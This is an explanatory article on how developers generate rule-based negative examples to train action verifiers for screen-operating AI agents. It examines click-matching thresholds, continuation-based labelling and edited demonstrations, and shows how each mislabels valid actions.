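# Rule-generated negative examples for training action verifiers: what counts as an incorrect action and the bias that follows

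## What an action verifier does and why it needs examples of mistakes

An action verifier is a model that judges whether a single action by an AI agent is correct. Many papers call it a critic or a step-level reward model. Developers train it on both correct and incorrect actions, but incorrect ones are much harder to obtain. Researchers have recorded thousands of people completing tasks on phones, websites and desktop computers, and nearly every action in those recordings is correct. So developers tend to produce incorrect actions by rule. They edit a recorded action so that it no longer fits, or they let an agent attempt the same step and label the attempt incorrect if it differs from the recording. Actions labeled incorrect are called negative examples, and the verifier learns any mistakes the rule makes in labeling them.

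Most of this work concerns agents that operate a screen. Such an agent starts from an instruction, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". At each step it also receives a screenshot and a history of its earlier actions, then outputs an action type with any arguments it needs, such as coordinates for a click, text for typing, or a direction for a swipe. The back and home buttons need no arguments. The agent uses a stop action to declare the task finished or impossible. Otherwise, the device carries out the action, a new screen appears, and the agent chooses again.

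The verifier receives the same input as the agent, plus the action the agent proposes. The verifier in *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), built at the phone maker Xiaomi, returns a verdict ("correct" or "wrong") and a probability for that verdict. Other verifiers add a written reason or suggest a better action.

Two collections of recorded tasks come up often in this literature. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, which contains 15,283 everyday tasks that people carried out in 833 Android apps. *GUI Odyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUI-Odyssey, which contains 7,735 longer tasks that move between apps and take 15.4 steps on average. Each recorded task is a demonstration, and the action the person took at a given step is the reference action for that step.

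### Before the action or after it

A verifier can judge an action before or after the device carries it out. The timing matters because some errors cannot be undone. Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe an agent that has to rename an audio file and proposes to click Delete, a mistake that must be caught beforehand to save the file. Other errors can be repaired in a few extra steps, such as getting a refund for a mistaken payment.

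A verifier that judges an action before it runs has to predict what the click would do, while one that judges afterwards can look at the result. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) compares the screenshots from before and after the action. If an agent meant to press "Order" but hit "Share" next to it, an unexpected pop-up reveals the mistake. Wanyan's team had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, do both jobs for the same phone agent, and it helped only when it judged afterwards. They attribute its failure to help beforehand to a poor understanding of what GUI operations lead to.

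A verifier often has to wait longer than one screen to judge an action, though. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, note that the next screen can usually show whether an action was carried out properly, while its purpose may become clear only several actions later. For example, a click may register correctly but open the wrong person's contact page. A mistake's error horizon is the number of steps before it can be recognised, and for some mistakes that is most of the task. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) splits the work accordingly between two critics. One judges whether the proposed action is a sensible plan given the current screen, and the other compares two consecutive screenshots to check whether the action did what it should.

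### What developers do with the verdict

The most direct use of an action verifier is to block a wrong action before the agent executes it. In *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the verifier can reject a proposed action and make the agent produce another, up to three attempts per step. A verifier that checks an action after execution cannot block it, but its verdict can make the agent retry or go back a step.

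In best-of-N selection, the agent proposes N actions for the same step and the one with the highest score goes ahead. Suppose the task is again to rename the audio file, N is 3, and the verifier returns these invented scores:

| Order proposed | Action | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Delete" | 0.12 |
| 2 | Swipe up | 0.34 |
| 3 | Click "Rename" | 0.91 |

The agent clicks "Rename". Without the verifier, it would have acted on its first proposal and deleted the file. But the verifier can only select from the candidates the agent proposes. Wang and colleagues choose the highest-scoring candidate among those judged correct, and if none is judged correct, they let the first candidate through. If "Rename" were not in the table, the agent would therefore delete the file, even though the verifier gave "Delete" the lowest score of the three. A system that blocks actions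 judged incorrect would prevent this.

The method also slows each step. When Wang's team ran open-source agents on their own hardware, a step took about 1.5 seconds with one candidate and 3.3 seconds with eight.

Best-of-N and blocking also use the scores differently. Plain best-of-N only needs the verifier to rank the actions correctly, so a verifier that scores every action far too low can still pick the best one. If the same verifier were used for blocking, it would reject nearly everything.

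A third use is to filter training data. Wu and colleagues had two agents produce 10,000 phone actions, then trained another model on the ones their verifier approved. A false rejection (a correct action that the verifier rejects) removes a usable example from the training data, while a missed error (an incorrect action that it accepts) trains the new model on a mistake.

The last use of a verifier is to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks and receives a score. For screen tasks, the score is usually given only at the end, for success or failure, so every action in the run gets the same credit, including the useless ones. A verifier can score each action separately. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) describes one model that provides these rewards during training and also verifies actions at inference.

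### Learning from labels

A verifier that outputs a probability usually learns by minimising binary cross-entropy. Let there be K training actions. For action k, let yₖ be 1 if its label is "correct" and 0 if its label is "incorrect", and let pₖ be the probability of "correct" that the verifier assigns to it. The loss is

L = −(1/K) Σₖ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given action. If the label is "correct", the action contributes −log pₖ, which is smaller the more confident the verifier was in the action. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If the label is "incorrect", these two losses are swapped.

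Without negative examples, the second term of the loss disappears, and the verifier can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by answering "correct" every time, regardless of what is on the screen. This is the simplest reason a verifier trained this way needs examples of mistakes.

Training also needs correct labels, because the penalty is calculated from the label even when the label is wrong. Suppose a rule marks a good action as incorrect, making it a mislabelled correct action. If the verifier gives it 0.9, the penalty is 2.30, the same as for giving 0.9 to a real mistake. Training then lowers the score of that good action, and probably the scores of others like it.

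### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose an agent proposes one action at each of 200 recorded steps, and a verifier judges all of them. The numbers below are made up.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is correct | 100 | 20 (false rejections) | 120 |
| Action is incorrect | 30 (missed errors) | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

- **Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that are right: (100 + 50) / 200, or 75%.
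- **Precision** is the share of accepted actions that are correct: 100 / 130, or 77%.
- **Recall** is the share of correct actions that the verifier accepts: 100 / 120, or 83%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 80%.
- **Step success rate** describes the agent and leaves the verifier out of it. In the sense that Wang and colleagues use, a step succeeds if both the action type and its arguments match the reference action. If "correct" in the table means just that, the agent's rate is 120 / 200, or 60%.

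F1 can be misleading here because its formula does not count the 50 mistakes that the first verifier caught. A verifier that accepts every action catches no mistakes, yet it has 100% recall, 60% precision and an F1 of 75%, only five points below the first verifier's.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set from Tencent for judges of desktop agents, therefore also reports specificity and negative predictive value. Specificity is the share of incorrect actions that the verifier rejects (50 / 80, or 63%, against 0% for the one that accepts everything). Negative predictive value is the share of rejections that are justified (50 / 70, or 71%).

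Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, faced the same problem when designing a reward for their verifier. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps would have given half the maximum score for calling every step correct. They multiplied the two rates instead, so a verifier that misses every step of either kind scores zero on a failed run's steps.

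### Why the mistakes are missing

People who collect demonstrations work hard to keep mistakes out. Li and colleagues trained their 20 annotators for several weeks and told them to avoid actions that were unnecessary or unrelated to the task. Lu and colleagues gave similar directions, then checked each recording and dropped those whose actions did not complete the instruction. This is sensible for teaching an agent by imitation. Some errors get through anyway, and Wanyan and colleagues warn that public datasets may contain wrong annotations, but those errors are not labelled as mistakes, so a verifier cannot learn from them.

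Running an agent on tasks will produce plenty of mistakes, but success or failure is recorded for the whole run, and the verifier needs a label for each step. Suppose a run of 20 steps fails because of a wrong click at step 14. Marking all 20 steps as incorrect produces at least 13 false labels. Successful runs have a similar problem, since marking every step as correct includes any detours and any mistakes the agent later fixed.

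Rahman's team studied long runs by agents that write software, work in a computer terminal or analyse scientific data, and had people mark the first mistake. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents recovered 72% of the time, since they can see from a failing test that something is broken, while terminal agents recovered only 19% of the time. These agents type commands and do not click on screens, so the percentages may not apply to agents that operate phones.

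The last step of a failed run is also a poor clue to what went wrong. It was correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, and about 43% of failures had no single decisive mistake.

For desktop agents, *CUARewardBench* treats a run's success and a step's correctness as separate questions. It deliberately includes labelled examples of bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

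### Four sources of negative examples

Editing demonstrations takes the least work. The developer takes a correct step and makes it wrong, for example by moving the click to another button or adding a stop action halfway through the task. This doesn't require running an agent or judging the result, and Wu and colleagues obtained about 150,000 negative examples in a similar way. But the mistakes are less realistic. Wang and colleagues object that a click at a random spot on the screen is unlike the errors agents really make, and a verifier that has learned to spot obvious mistakes may accept plausible ones, which are called hard negatives.

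The second source of negative examples is an agent's own attempts, labeled by a rule. Wang's team ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on the training portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey and compared each proposed action with the reference action. Their first round yielded roughly 137,000 negatives. The mistakes come from an agent, but collecting them adds computing costs, and the comparison can mark a valid action as wrong, because many tasks have more than one valid next step and the recording shows only one.

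A person can judge an action by looking at it and can allow for alternative routes, at least when they know the app. But this is slow. *GUI-Shepherd* uses 52,000 human-scored interactions, which is a lot for this kind of data but still far fewer than rules produce. People also disagree. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently look for the first mistake in each run, with a third to settle disputes. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on which step it was, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but careful readers still disagree on a fair number of steps.

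Finally, a developer can have a stronger model label the steps. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Kimi K3 score the steps of desktop runs, then trained a smaller model on its answers because the smaller one often misread what had changed on the screen. In *SEAgent* (2025), a model reads a whole failed run and identifies the first wrong step. That step becomes a negative example and the steps before it become positive ones, so each failed run supplies only one negative. Labels from a model cost less than labels from people and, unlike a fixed rule, can take context into account. But the model also makes mistakes, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the negatives GPT-4o picked out for them contained substantial noise.

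Developers also combine these sources. Wanyan and colleagues let an agent attempt recorded steps and labelled the attempts by rule. Because they knew the rule marked some correct actions as wrong, they also had GPT-4o judge the attempts and kept only the examples on which it agreed with the rule. This removes many bad labels, but it can also remove mistakes that GPT-4o missed, and those may be the most useful examples for training a verifier.

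## Deciding when an action counts as incorrect

Before a rule can produce negative examples, someone has to decide what makes an action incorrect. Researchers use at least four definitions, and a sensible action can be correct under one and incorrect under another. In an example from *Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to "Buy a solid black sweater", and its options include "Buy Now", "Add to Cart", a cart icon and Back. Suppose the person who recorded the demonstration tapped "Buy Now".

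The simplest definition is that an action is incorrect if it differs from the reference action. Wang and colleagues labelled their negatives this way. A program can apply this definition to any recorded step without opening the app. But if the reference is a different action, "Add to Cart" is labelled incorrect even when a user buying a sweater would still get it.

Sun's team judge an action by whether it advances the task. Tapping "Add to Cart" advances the task, even though it adds a step. Tapping the cart icon doesn't, because the sweater isn't in the cart yet.

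A more lenient definition counts an action as incorrect only if it makes the goal unreachable. By that standard, selecting the cart icon is also acceptable, since the agent can return to the product page and continue. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this definition to label steps in failed runs.

Finally, an action can be incorrect because it didn't have the effect that the annotator or the agent intended. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the element that the annotator marked. Others use the agent's own intention. *PACT* (2026) describes a program that extracts the planned action from the agent's reasoning and compares it with the action the agent then outputs. This catches an agent that plans to press one button and gives the coordinates of another, but not an agent that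 plans to press Back and does so when pressing Back is pointless.

The table applies all four definitions and treats the intention as the agent's own. The last row uses the earlier example of the agent that has to rename an audio file.

| Action | Differs from the reference? | Fails to advance the task? | Puts the goal out of reach? | Misses its intended effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to Cart" | Yes | No | No | No |
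| Cart icon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Buy Now", but the tap does not register | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Delete", when the task is to rename the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The best definition depends on the verifier's job. A verifier that blocks irreversible mistakes needs to recognise actions that put the goal out of reach, and blocking a reversible action such as "Add to Cart" would only be a nuisance. A verifier that ranks candidates in best-of-N selection should also prefer actions that make progress. Comparison with the reference action is popular mainly because it needs only the recording, while the other definitions require someone to run the app or judge what would happen.

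### What counts as a match

Two people who tap the same button will rarely hit the same pixel, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Wang's and Xiao's teams both require the same action type, then differ on the arguments:

| Action type | Wang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Within 14% of "screen distance" of the reference click | Inside the box around the reference element |
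| Swipe | Same direction | No further condition given |
| Type text | Same text after normalisation | Equivalent meaning |

The click rule affects the most labels. Clicks make up about 62% of the actions in an AndroidControl test set, according to *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), and 64% of a sample of 300 negatives that Wang's team examined.

Rules for matching swipes can accept incorrect actions. A rule that compares only direction ignores where the swipe starts, so an agent that scrolls the wrong one of two lists still gets a match. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a collection of phone recordings, compares only the axis, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

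Normalising text before comparing it removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, but it can also remove differences that do. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) converts text to lower case and deletes everything except letters and digits. A stray full stop then doesn't count as an error, but "12.50" and "1250" become identical, so an agent that enters the wrong price could be marked correct.

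Other rules accept partial overlap. In *Lightweight Neural App Control* (2024), typed text counts as correct if its Jaccard index with the reference exceeds 0.5. Counted over words, this index is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The rule sensibly accepts a singular in place of a plural and rejects "Detroit" in place of "Las Vegas". But "wake up at 6 am" and "wake up at 7 am" share four of six distinct words, for an index of 0.67, so the rule would also accept an alarm set an hour late. It would be better to check whether the two texts mean the same thing, but no simple string comparison can do that.

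### The 14% threshold

Wang's click threshold goes back to *Android in the Wild*, where two taps match if they are within "14% screen distance" of each other. Lu and colleagues adopted it for GUI-Odyssey. The phrase doesn't specify what the 14% is a percentage of, and on a tall phone screen, 14% of the height is much longer than 14% of the width.

Later papers interpret the 14% distance limit in three ways. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) takes it as a share of the screen's width. *PACT* uses the diagonal, as does *Learning with Challenges*, which cites GUI-Odyssey for the figure. *See, Think, Act* (2025) converts positions to a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, then accepts distances up to 140 units. On a real phone, the accepted area is an ellipse that is taller than it is wide. A copy of what appears to be the original matching code, *action matching*,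 also uses scaled coordinates, so this may be what the 14% first meant.

The table shows the tolerances under the three readings for a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels. The last column is the area of the accepted region when the reference click is far from the screen edges.

| 14% of | Reach sideways | Reach up or down | Share of the screen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen width | 151 px | 151 px | 3% |
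| Each dimension, after scaling | 151 px | 336 px | 6% |
| Screen diagonal | 368 px | 368 px | 16% |

Suppose a menu has "Rename" with "Delete" directly below it, and each entry is 500 pixels wide and 150 pixels high. The person who recorded the task tapped the middle of "Rename", at (790, 1075), and the agent taps the middle of "Delete", at (790, 1225). The two taps are 150 pixels apart, which is within the tolerance on all three readings of Wang's rule, so that rule would label the agent's tap as correct. Xiao's rule rejects it because it falls outside the box around "Rename", which ends at y = 1150.

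With larger buttons, the label depends on which version is used. If the two centres were 300 pixels apart vertically, the scaled and diagonal versions would accept "Delete", but the width version would reject it. If they were 300 pixels apart horizontally, only the diagonal version would accept it.

The threshold also rejects some correct clicks. Suppose a search field runs from 40 to 1040 pixels across the screen and the reference click is in the middle. An agent that clicks 400 pixels to the right hits the same field and opens the same keyboard, but the click counts as incorrect under all three readings. *Android in the Wild* avoided this error by also accepting two taps inside the same detected box. However, it first enlarged the box to 240% of its size, which makes it more likely to accept a tap on a neighbouring button. Lu and Wang mention only the distance in their descriptions of the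 click rule.

*See, Think, Act*, which is about switches in settings menus, calls the 14% threshold "overly permissive" for them and uses 4% instead. On the same phone, 4% is 43 pixels sideways and 96 pixels up or down.

I see little reason for a distance threshold when a dataset records the boxes, as AndroidControl does. Li and colleagues used the boxes when they published that dataset. Wang's team write that they followed the protocols of both datasets, but only GUI-Odyssey's protocol includes the 14% rule.

 

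Bounding boxes also have errors, but these look small. On a code-hosting site that Yuan and colleagues tested, only 2.6% of clickable elements had a box where clicks did nothing in at least a tenth of the area.

### Valid actions that fail to match

Even a perfect click rule compares the agent's click with one person's choice, so it can label a correct action as incorrect. This can happen in several ways, most simply when two elements do the same thing. In an online shop, the picture and the title of a product usually open the same page. *Lightweight Neural App Control* describes a click on an element that nearly coincided with the reference element and would have opened the same text bar. The paper's relaxed rule counts this click as correct, but a strict rule would count it as incorrect.

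The agent may also take a different route from the person's. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight, where a user could tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or follow an "Explore Trips" shortcut. Or the agent may take the same steps in a different order. If the person entered a name and then a phone number, an agent that starts with the phone number gets a negative label, although the finished form would be identical.

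Wang's team reported that their verifier failed to steer an agent to the expected action because the agent's options included both tapping a Back icon and using the system's Back action. Both did what the task needed, but the benchmark counted only one as correct. Li and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem, so their matching rule treats the system's Back action as equivalent to clicking the on-screen "Back" button, and opening an app as equivalent to clicking an element with the app's name. Such exceptions are easy to apply, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

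An agent's correct action can fail to match the reference action when the instruction is too vague to single out one action or when the annotator made a mistake.

### How often a mismatch is valid

The important figure for training a verifier is the share of rule-labelled negatives that are actually valid actions. Published audits mostly measure a slightly different figure.

Im's team had annotators mark every valid action on 4,173 screens from 508 phone tasks. They found an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen and concluded that a dataset with one reference action has "up to a 66% chance" of penalising a valid action. The figure is (2.95 − 1) / 2.95, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to pick each valid action. But agents have learned from people and tend to choose what people choose.

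Another result from the same paper suggests that the 66% is probably much too high. An agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of the tasks when any valid action counted, and 27.36% when only the reference action did. So in about 64% of the tasks it completed with valid actions, it chose the reference action at every step. Assuming the same chance at each step, if valid actions had differed from the reference 66% of the time, that share would have been below 0.5% for five-step tasks (0.34⁵). A share of 64% implies that valid actions differed from the reference about 9% of the time if the tasks had five steps, or 5% if they had eight.

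That still isn't the share of negatives that are valid. Let v be the share of the agent's actions that are valid, and m the share of those valid actions that miss the reference. If the rule rejects every invalid action, then

share of negatives that are valid = vm / (vm + 1 − v)

The GPT-4.1 agent chose a valid action 81% of the time. With m at 7%, the formula implies that 23% of the negatives from this agent would be mislabelled. This rough estimate could well be too low, because completed tasks are likely to have fewer alternatives.

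Better agents also produce worse negatives under this formula. If m stays at 7%, an agent that is right half the time would have 7% of its negatives mislabelled, while one that is right 95% of the time would have 57% mislabelled. The better agent makes few real mistakes, so valid mismatches make up more of what the rule rejects.

Yuan's team measured directly how often clicks outside the annotated box still have the right outcome. They wrote a program that clicks a point on a live web page, blocks any request that would change the server, and records what happens, such as a new page or dialog opening. They ran it on clicks from three models that had been told which element to click. Of the clicks that landed outside the box, about one in five had the right outcome on a code-hosting site and about one in three in an online shop. When the team rewrote the instructions to sound like a user's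 request, the shares were 14.3% on the code-hosting site and 34.8% in the shop.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still screenshots, so clicks outside the box had to be judged by eye. Of 360 such clicks from 11 models, 6.4% were valid. The share was 14.4% on web pages and 1.0% on phone screens. The strongest models had the highest share, as the formula would predict.

The 1% for phones is only partly reassuring. These models had a named element to find, so the audit could detect a duplicate of that element but not a different route through the task, which is probably the larger source of wrong labels on phones.

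In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) audited one of the datasets that Wang's team used. They collected the items that three agents all failed, had a language model look for the cause and propose a correction, and had experts check a large sample of its work. They conclude that about 30% of the benchmark is ambiguous, has several valid answers or is factually wrong. After their corrections, the best model's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, to 76.5%.

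Neither number measures the rate of mislabelled negatives. The 30% includes vague instructions as well as valid alternatives. Part of the improvement comes from scoring clicks against the element's box instead of a point, so it reflects the matching rule as well as the data. The audit covered only items that every agent failed, so it would miss a flawed item that one agent happened to match.

The main paper gives no such rate for GAIA's own negatives. Wang's team report the action types of the 300 sampled negatives, but not how many of the actions were valid. Checking those 300 by hand would have been an easy way to find out.

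### What better labels cost

One remedy is to accept several actions per screen. Im's team kept one recorded route through each task and added alternative actions at every step. Two language models suggested candidates, human annotators added and removed some, and three people voted on each screen. On 105 tasks, these labels agreed with human judges 94.72% of the time, compared with 50.15% for labels that accepted only one action. The agent's success rate was 16% under the single-action labels and 32% according to the judges.

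The team visited 991 pages to record one route, and they estimate that recording every valid route would have taken about 6,533. However, when an agent picks a valid but roundabout action, the test moves it back to the recorded route, which is usually the shortest. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, this raised the measured success rate to 48%, while the human judges found 17%.

A verifier's training set would also be much larger than a test set. Sun's team drew roughly 191,000 training steps from AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, about 46 times as many screens as Im's team annotated. Collecting three votes on each would take a huge amount of work, even if a model suggested the candidates. A developer could annotate only the mismatches, or a random sample of them to estimate the error rate.

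Running the action avoids the annotation, since Yuan's program needs only the existing boxes. On repeated trials, the program gave the same outcome at least 97.9% of the time. But it needs a live application that it can return to the same state after each click, which rules out most commercial apps. It also tests only whether two clicks have the same immediate result. Paying through a different menu leads to a different next screen, so the program would count it as a different outcome.

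Human judges can assess all these cases. The three judges in Im's study read complete records of the agent's runs and agreed with one another 93% of the time.

### Labelling a step by what happens next

Xiao and colleagues label steps without using a reference action. When a run succeeds, they label every step as correct. When a run fails, they go back to each intermediate step and let the agent continue from there five times. If any continuation completes the task, they label the step as correct.

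The rule handles alternative routes well, since it doesn't matter how the agent reaches the goal. Its weakness is that the label depends on the agent as well as on the step. If one continuation succeeds with probability q, and the five are independent, the step gets the label "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵:

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that the step is labelled "correct" |
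|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |

The rule labels a step as incorrect only if all five continuations from it fail. If a weak agent takes a good step in a difficult task but finishes such tasks only 10% of the time, all five continuations fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the good step becomes a negative example. If a strong agent opens the wrong page but recovers half the time, the rule labels that mistake as correct in 97% of cases.

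Recovery rates of this size are realistic. Rahman and colleagues found a rate of 30.5% for agents that don't operate screens, and at that rate the rule would label 84% of mistakes as correct.

Using more continuations makes a weak agent less likely to fail all of them after a good step, but it also makes a strong agent more likely to recover from a bad one. The rule can't prevent both kinds of mislabeling because it only tests whether success is still possible. With five continuations, a step that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 40% would still be labeled "correct" 92% of the time. Comparing the success rates before and after the step would reveal the drop, but five continuations are too few to estimate either rate well.

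The labels also depend on what decides whether a continuation succeeded. In Xiao's system, this is the reward model that the labels will later train. If it misclassifies 5% of failed continuations as successful, a step that has made the task impossible still has a 23% chance of being labeled correct. A mistake that the model tends to miss can therefore become a positive example in its next round of training.

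The method also takes a lot of device time. A failed run with ten intermediate steps requires 50 continuations, each with several actions on a working device, and the device must return to the right state before each one. Xiao's team used this kind of exploration for about 59,000 of their 517,000 training examples and recorded data for the rest.

### Four levels instead of two

Much of the disagreement comes from having only two labels. "Add to Cart" is worse than "Buy Now" and better than the cart icon, but a binary scheme groups it with one or the other. Sun and colleagues therefore built BBBench, a verifier test set that sorts actions into four levels. It contains 18,192 candidate actions on 591 screens from Im's dataset, about 31 per screen.

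Annotators first decide whether the action advances the task. If it does, they ask whether it is the most efficient choice. If it doesn't, they ask whether it is at least related to the instruction.

| Level | Meaning | In the sweater task | Share of BBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Advances the task efficiently | "Buy Now" | 8.9% |
| Suboptimal | Advances the task with unnecessary steps | "Add to Cart" | 3.6% |
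| Semantic distractor | Related to the task, but makes no progress | Cart icon | 15.8% |
| Unrelated error | Has no connection to the task | Back | 71.8% |

Suboptimal actions are hard to distinguish from semantic distractors. For example, someone looking for a product's specifications might open "User Reviews", which could contain the answer or waste their time. Three annotators label each action separately. If they disagree, the team runs the action in an emulator (a simulated phone), and a senior annotator decides based on the result.

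BBBench's action counts give another estimate of how often a single reference action leads to wrong labels. The benchmark has 2,264 optimal or suboptimal actions, or 3.8 per screen. If a rule accepted one of them on each screen and rejected everything else, 9.5% of its negatives would be valid actions. Most of the other negatives would be unrelated errors, which a competent agent seldom proposes. Excluding those errors raises the share of valid actions to 37%. The rate for an actual agent would differ because it doesn't propose all the remaining actions equally often, but the wrong labels are clearly concentrated among the plausible negatives.

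The four levels rank actions by progress and relevance, not harm. If an agent has to rename an audio file, "Delete" is probably a semantic distractor, since it is in the same menu and acts on the same file. Pressing Back would be an unrelated error, one level lower. A verifier that reproduced this ranking perfectly would prefer deleting the file to leaving the menu, so a developer who wants to block irreversible actions would need a separate label for them.

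## Making incorrect actions by editing correct demonstrations

An editing rule can change the action in a recorded step, its place in the sequence, or the screen that follows. Each rule relies on the change making the step incorrect, but each has cases where the edited action is still fine.

Most of these edits work on the invented demonstration below. The task is "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and the clock app is already open.

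| Step | Screen | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of alarms | Click "+" |
| 2 | New-alarm form | Click the time field |
| 3 | New-alarm form, time field selected | Type "6:00" |
| 4 | New-alarm form | Click "Sat" |
| 5 | New-alarm form | Click "Save" |

After step 5 the agent should stop. Each screen has 30 elements that respond to a click.

### Clicking the wrong element

The simplest edit is to move the click. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a verifier for single clicks. It takes a short instruction, such as "the Save button", and a screenshot with a hollow red circle at the proposed position, and checks whether the circle is in the right place.

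The training data come from screenshots in which each instruction is paired with a box around the matching element. For a positive example, the developers put the circle at the centre of that box. For a negative one, they put it at the centre of a different box on the same screenshot, or at a random point outside the correct box. This gave them 730,000 examples, half of them negative.

Since each instruction describes a single element, alternative routes through a task can't cause wrong labels here. Duplicate elements still can, and so can boxes that don't match the clickable area. On many settings screens, clicking the word "Vibrate" flips the switch beside it, so a click outside the switch's box does what the instruction asks. Boxes can also be nested. If a whole list row counts as an element and the correct button is in the middle of it, the centre of the "wrong" box falls on the correct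 button.

Wang and colleagues object that random clicks are unrealistic, and the objection applies here because many of the random points will fall on empty background. A click at the centre of another box at least lands on something a user might want to click.

*V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough rule for a phone agent that consists mostly of a verifier. At each step, a program lists every available action, the verifier scores them all, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The program finds the screen's elements in the description that Android provides for accessibility tools such as screen readers. It adds six actions that don't depend on a visible element: opening an app, waiting, Home, Back, declaring the task complete and answering a question.

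The same lists supply the training data. Annotators choose the correct action at each step, with the partly trained verifier doing much of the work in later rounds. Every other action on the list becomes a negative example, and the developers pair it with the correct one. If the verifier gives the correct action a score of s⁺ and the other a score of s⁻, the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

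The loss is 0.69 when the correct and incorrect actions score equally, 0.13 when the correct action scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The rule assumes that the chosen action is better than every other action on the screen. But at step 2 of the alarm task, the agent could just as well click "Sat" first and set the time afterwards. Neither click is better, yet the verifier learns to prefer the time field. The pairwise loss limits the damage because it only trains the verifier to rank "Sat" lower, whereas binary cross-entropy would push the probability that "Sat" is correct towards zero.

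Dai's team produced 110,000 pairs. Phone screens have about 20 interactive elements on average, but one element may allow several actions, and the team reports that pairing yields about 50 examples per step. At that rate, 110,000 pairs come from only about 2,200 recorded steps, so the number of negatives is a poor guide to how many different screens a verifier was trained on.

These pairs don't include typed text. The verifier scores "type into the time field" before any text exists, and a language model fills in "6:00" only if that action scores highest. So no negative example can contain the wrong time.

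Sun and colleagues build a similar list from the screenshot alone. OmniParser V2, a program that detects interface elements in images, finds every element that looks interactive, and all but the recorded target become negatives. Simple rules add scrolling and typing actions. They train the verifier with a loss that compares the recorded action with all the negatives at once, so the other actions only have to score lower than the recorded one. They chose this loss partly because binary labels penalize valid but less direct actions as much as real mistakes. In a second training stage, they add actions that a model proposed and that don't match the recorded one.

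Wu and colleagues keep far fewer elements per screen. They also run OmniParser V2, but where a dataset records its own element boxes, they keep only detections whose intersection over union with a recorded box exceeds 0.7. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a detected box and a recorded box both measure 200 by 100 pixels, but the detected box is 40 pixels too far to the right, they share 16,000 of 24,000 pixels, or 0.67, so they drop the element. They then divide the screen into a 2 by 2 grid and sample at most one wrong element from each cell.

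The grid spreads the negatives over the screen, but the most likely mistakes are often next to the right element. Suppose the seven weekday buttons are in one row across the alarm form. The most likely wrong clicks at step 4 are the other six days, but the row crosses two cells, so the grid can keep at most two of them.

The grid also makes isolated elements more likely to be selected. If one cell contains 2 candidates and another contains 14, random sampling within a cell gives each candidate a 1 in 2 chance in the first and a 1 in 14 chance in the second. Menus, toolbars and lists fill the crowded cells, where an agent is most likely to confuse one element with its neighbour.

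### Asking a model to write the mistake

A rule that picks elements at random can't distinguish a plausible mistake from an implausible one. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, therefore use a model to edit the action. The model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, is open-weight and can read screenshots. It receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current screen, the recorded action and a list of 12 kinds of error from the literature on computer agents. It selects the kind that best suits the step and rewrites the action accordingly.

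One kind of incorrect action is meant for the right element but clicks the inactive space beside it. For step 5 of the alarm task, the model might produce a click just below "Save" but keep the description "Click Save to store the alarm". Another kind skips a prerequisite, such as selecting a search field before typing in it. A third targets an element that isn't on the screen.

That description could mislead a verifier because it is sensible and only the coordinates are wrong. Lee's team hide the description in 30% of the examples and draw a red X at the proposed position, so that the verifier has to check what is under it.

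The examples also include a written explanation of what the action does. For a recorded action, the model can compare screenshots from before and after. Nobody carried out the rewritten action, so its explanation uses a preset outcome, such as "nothing happens" for a click on inactive space. This is usually right, but on many phones a tap outside a pop-up closes it. If the task is to dismiss the pop-up, the example labels a correct action as incorrect.

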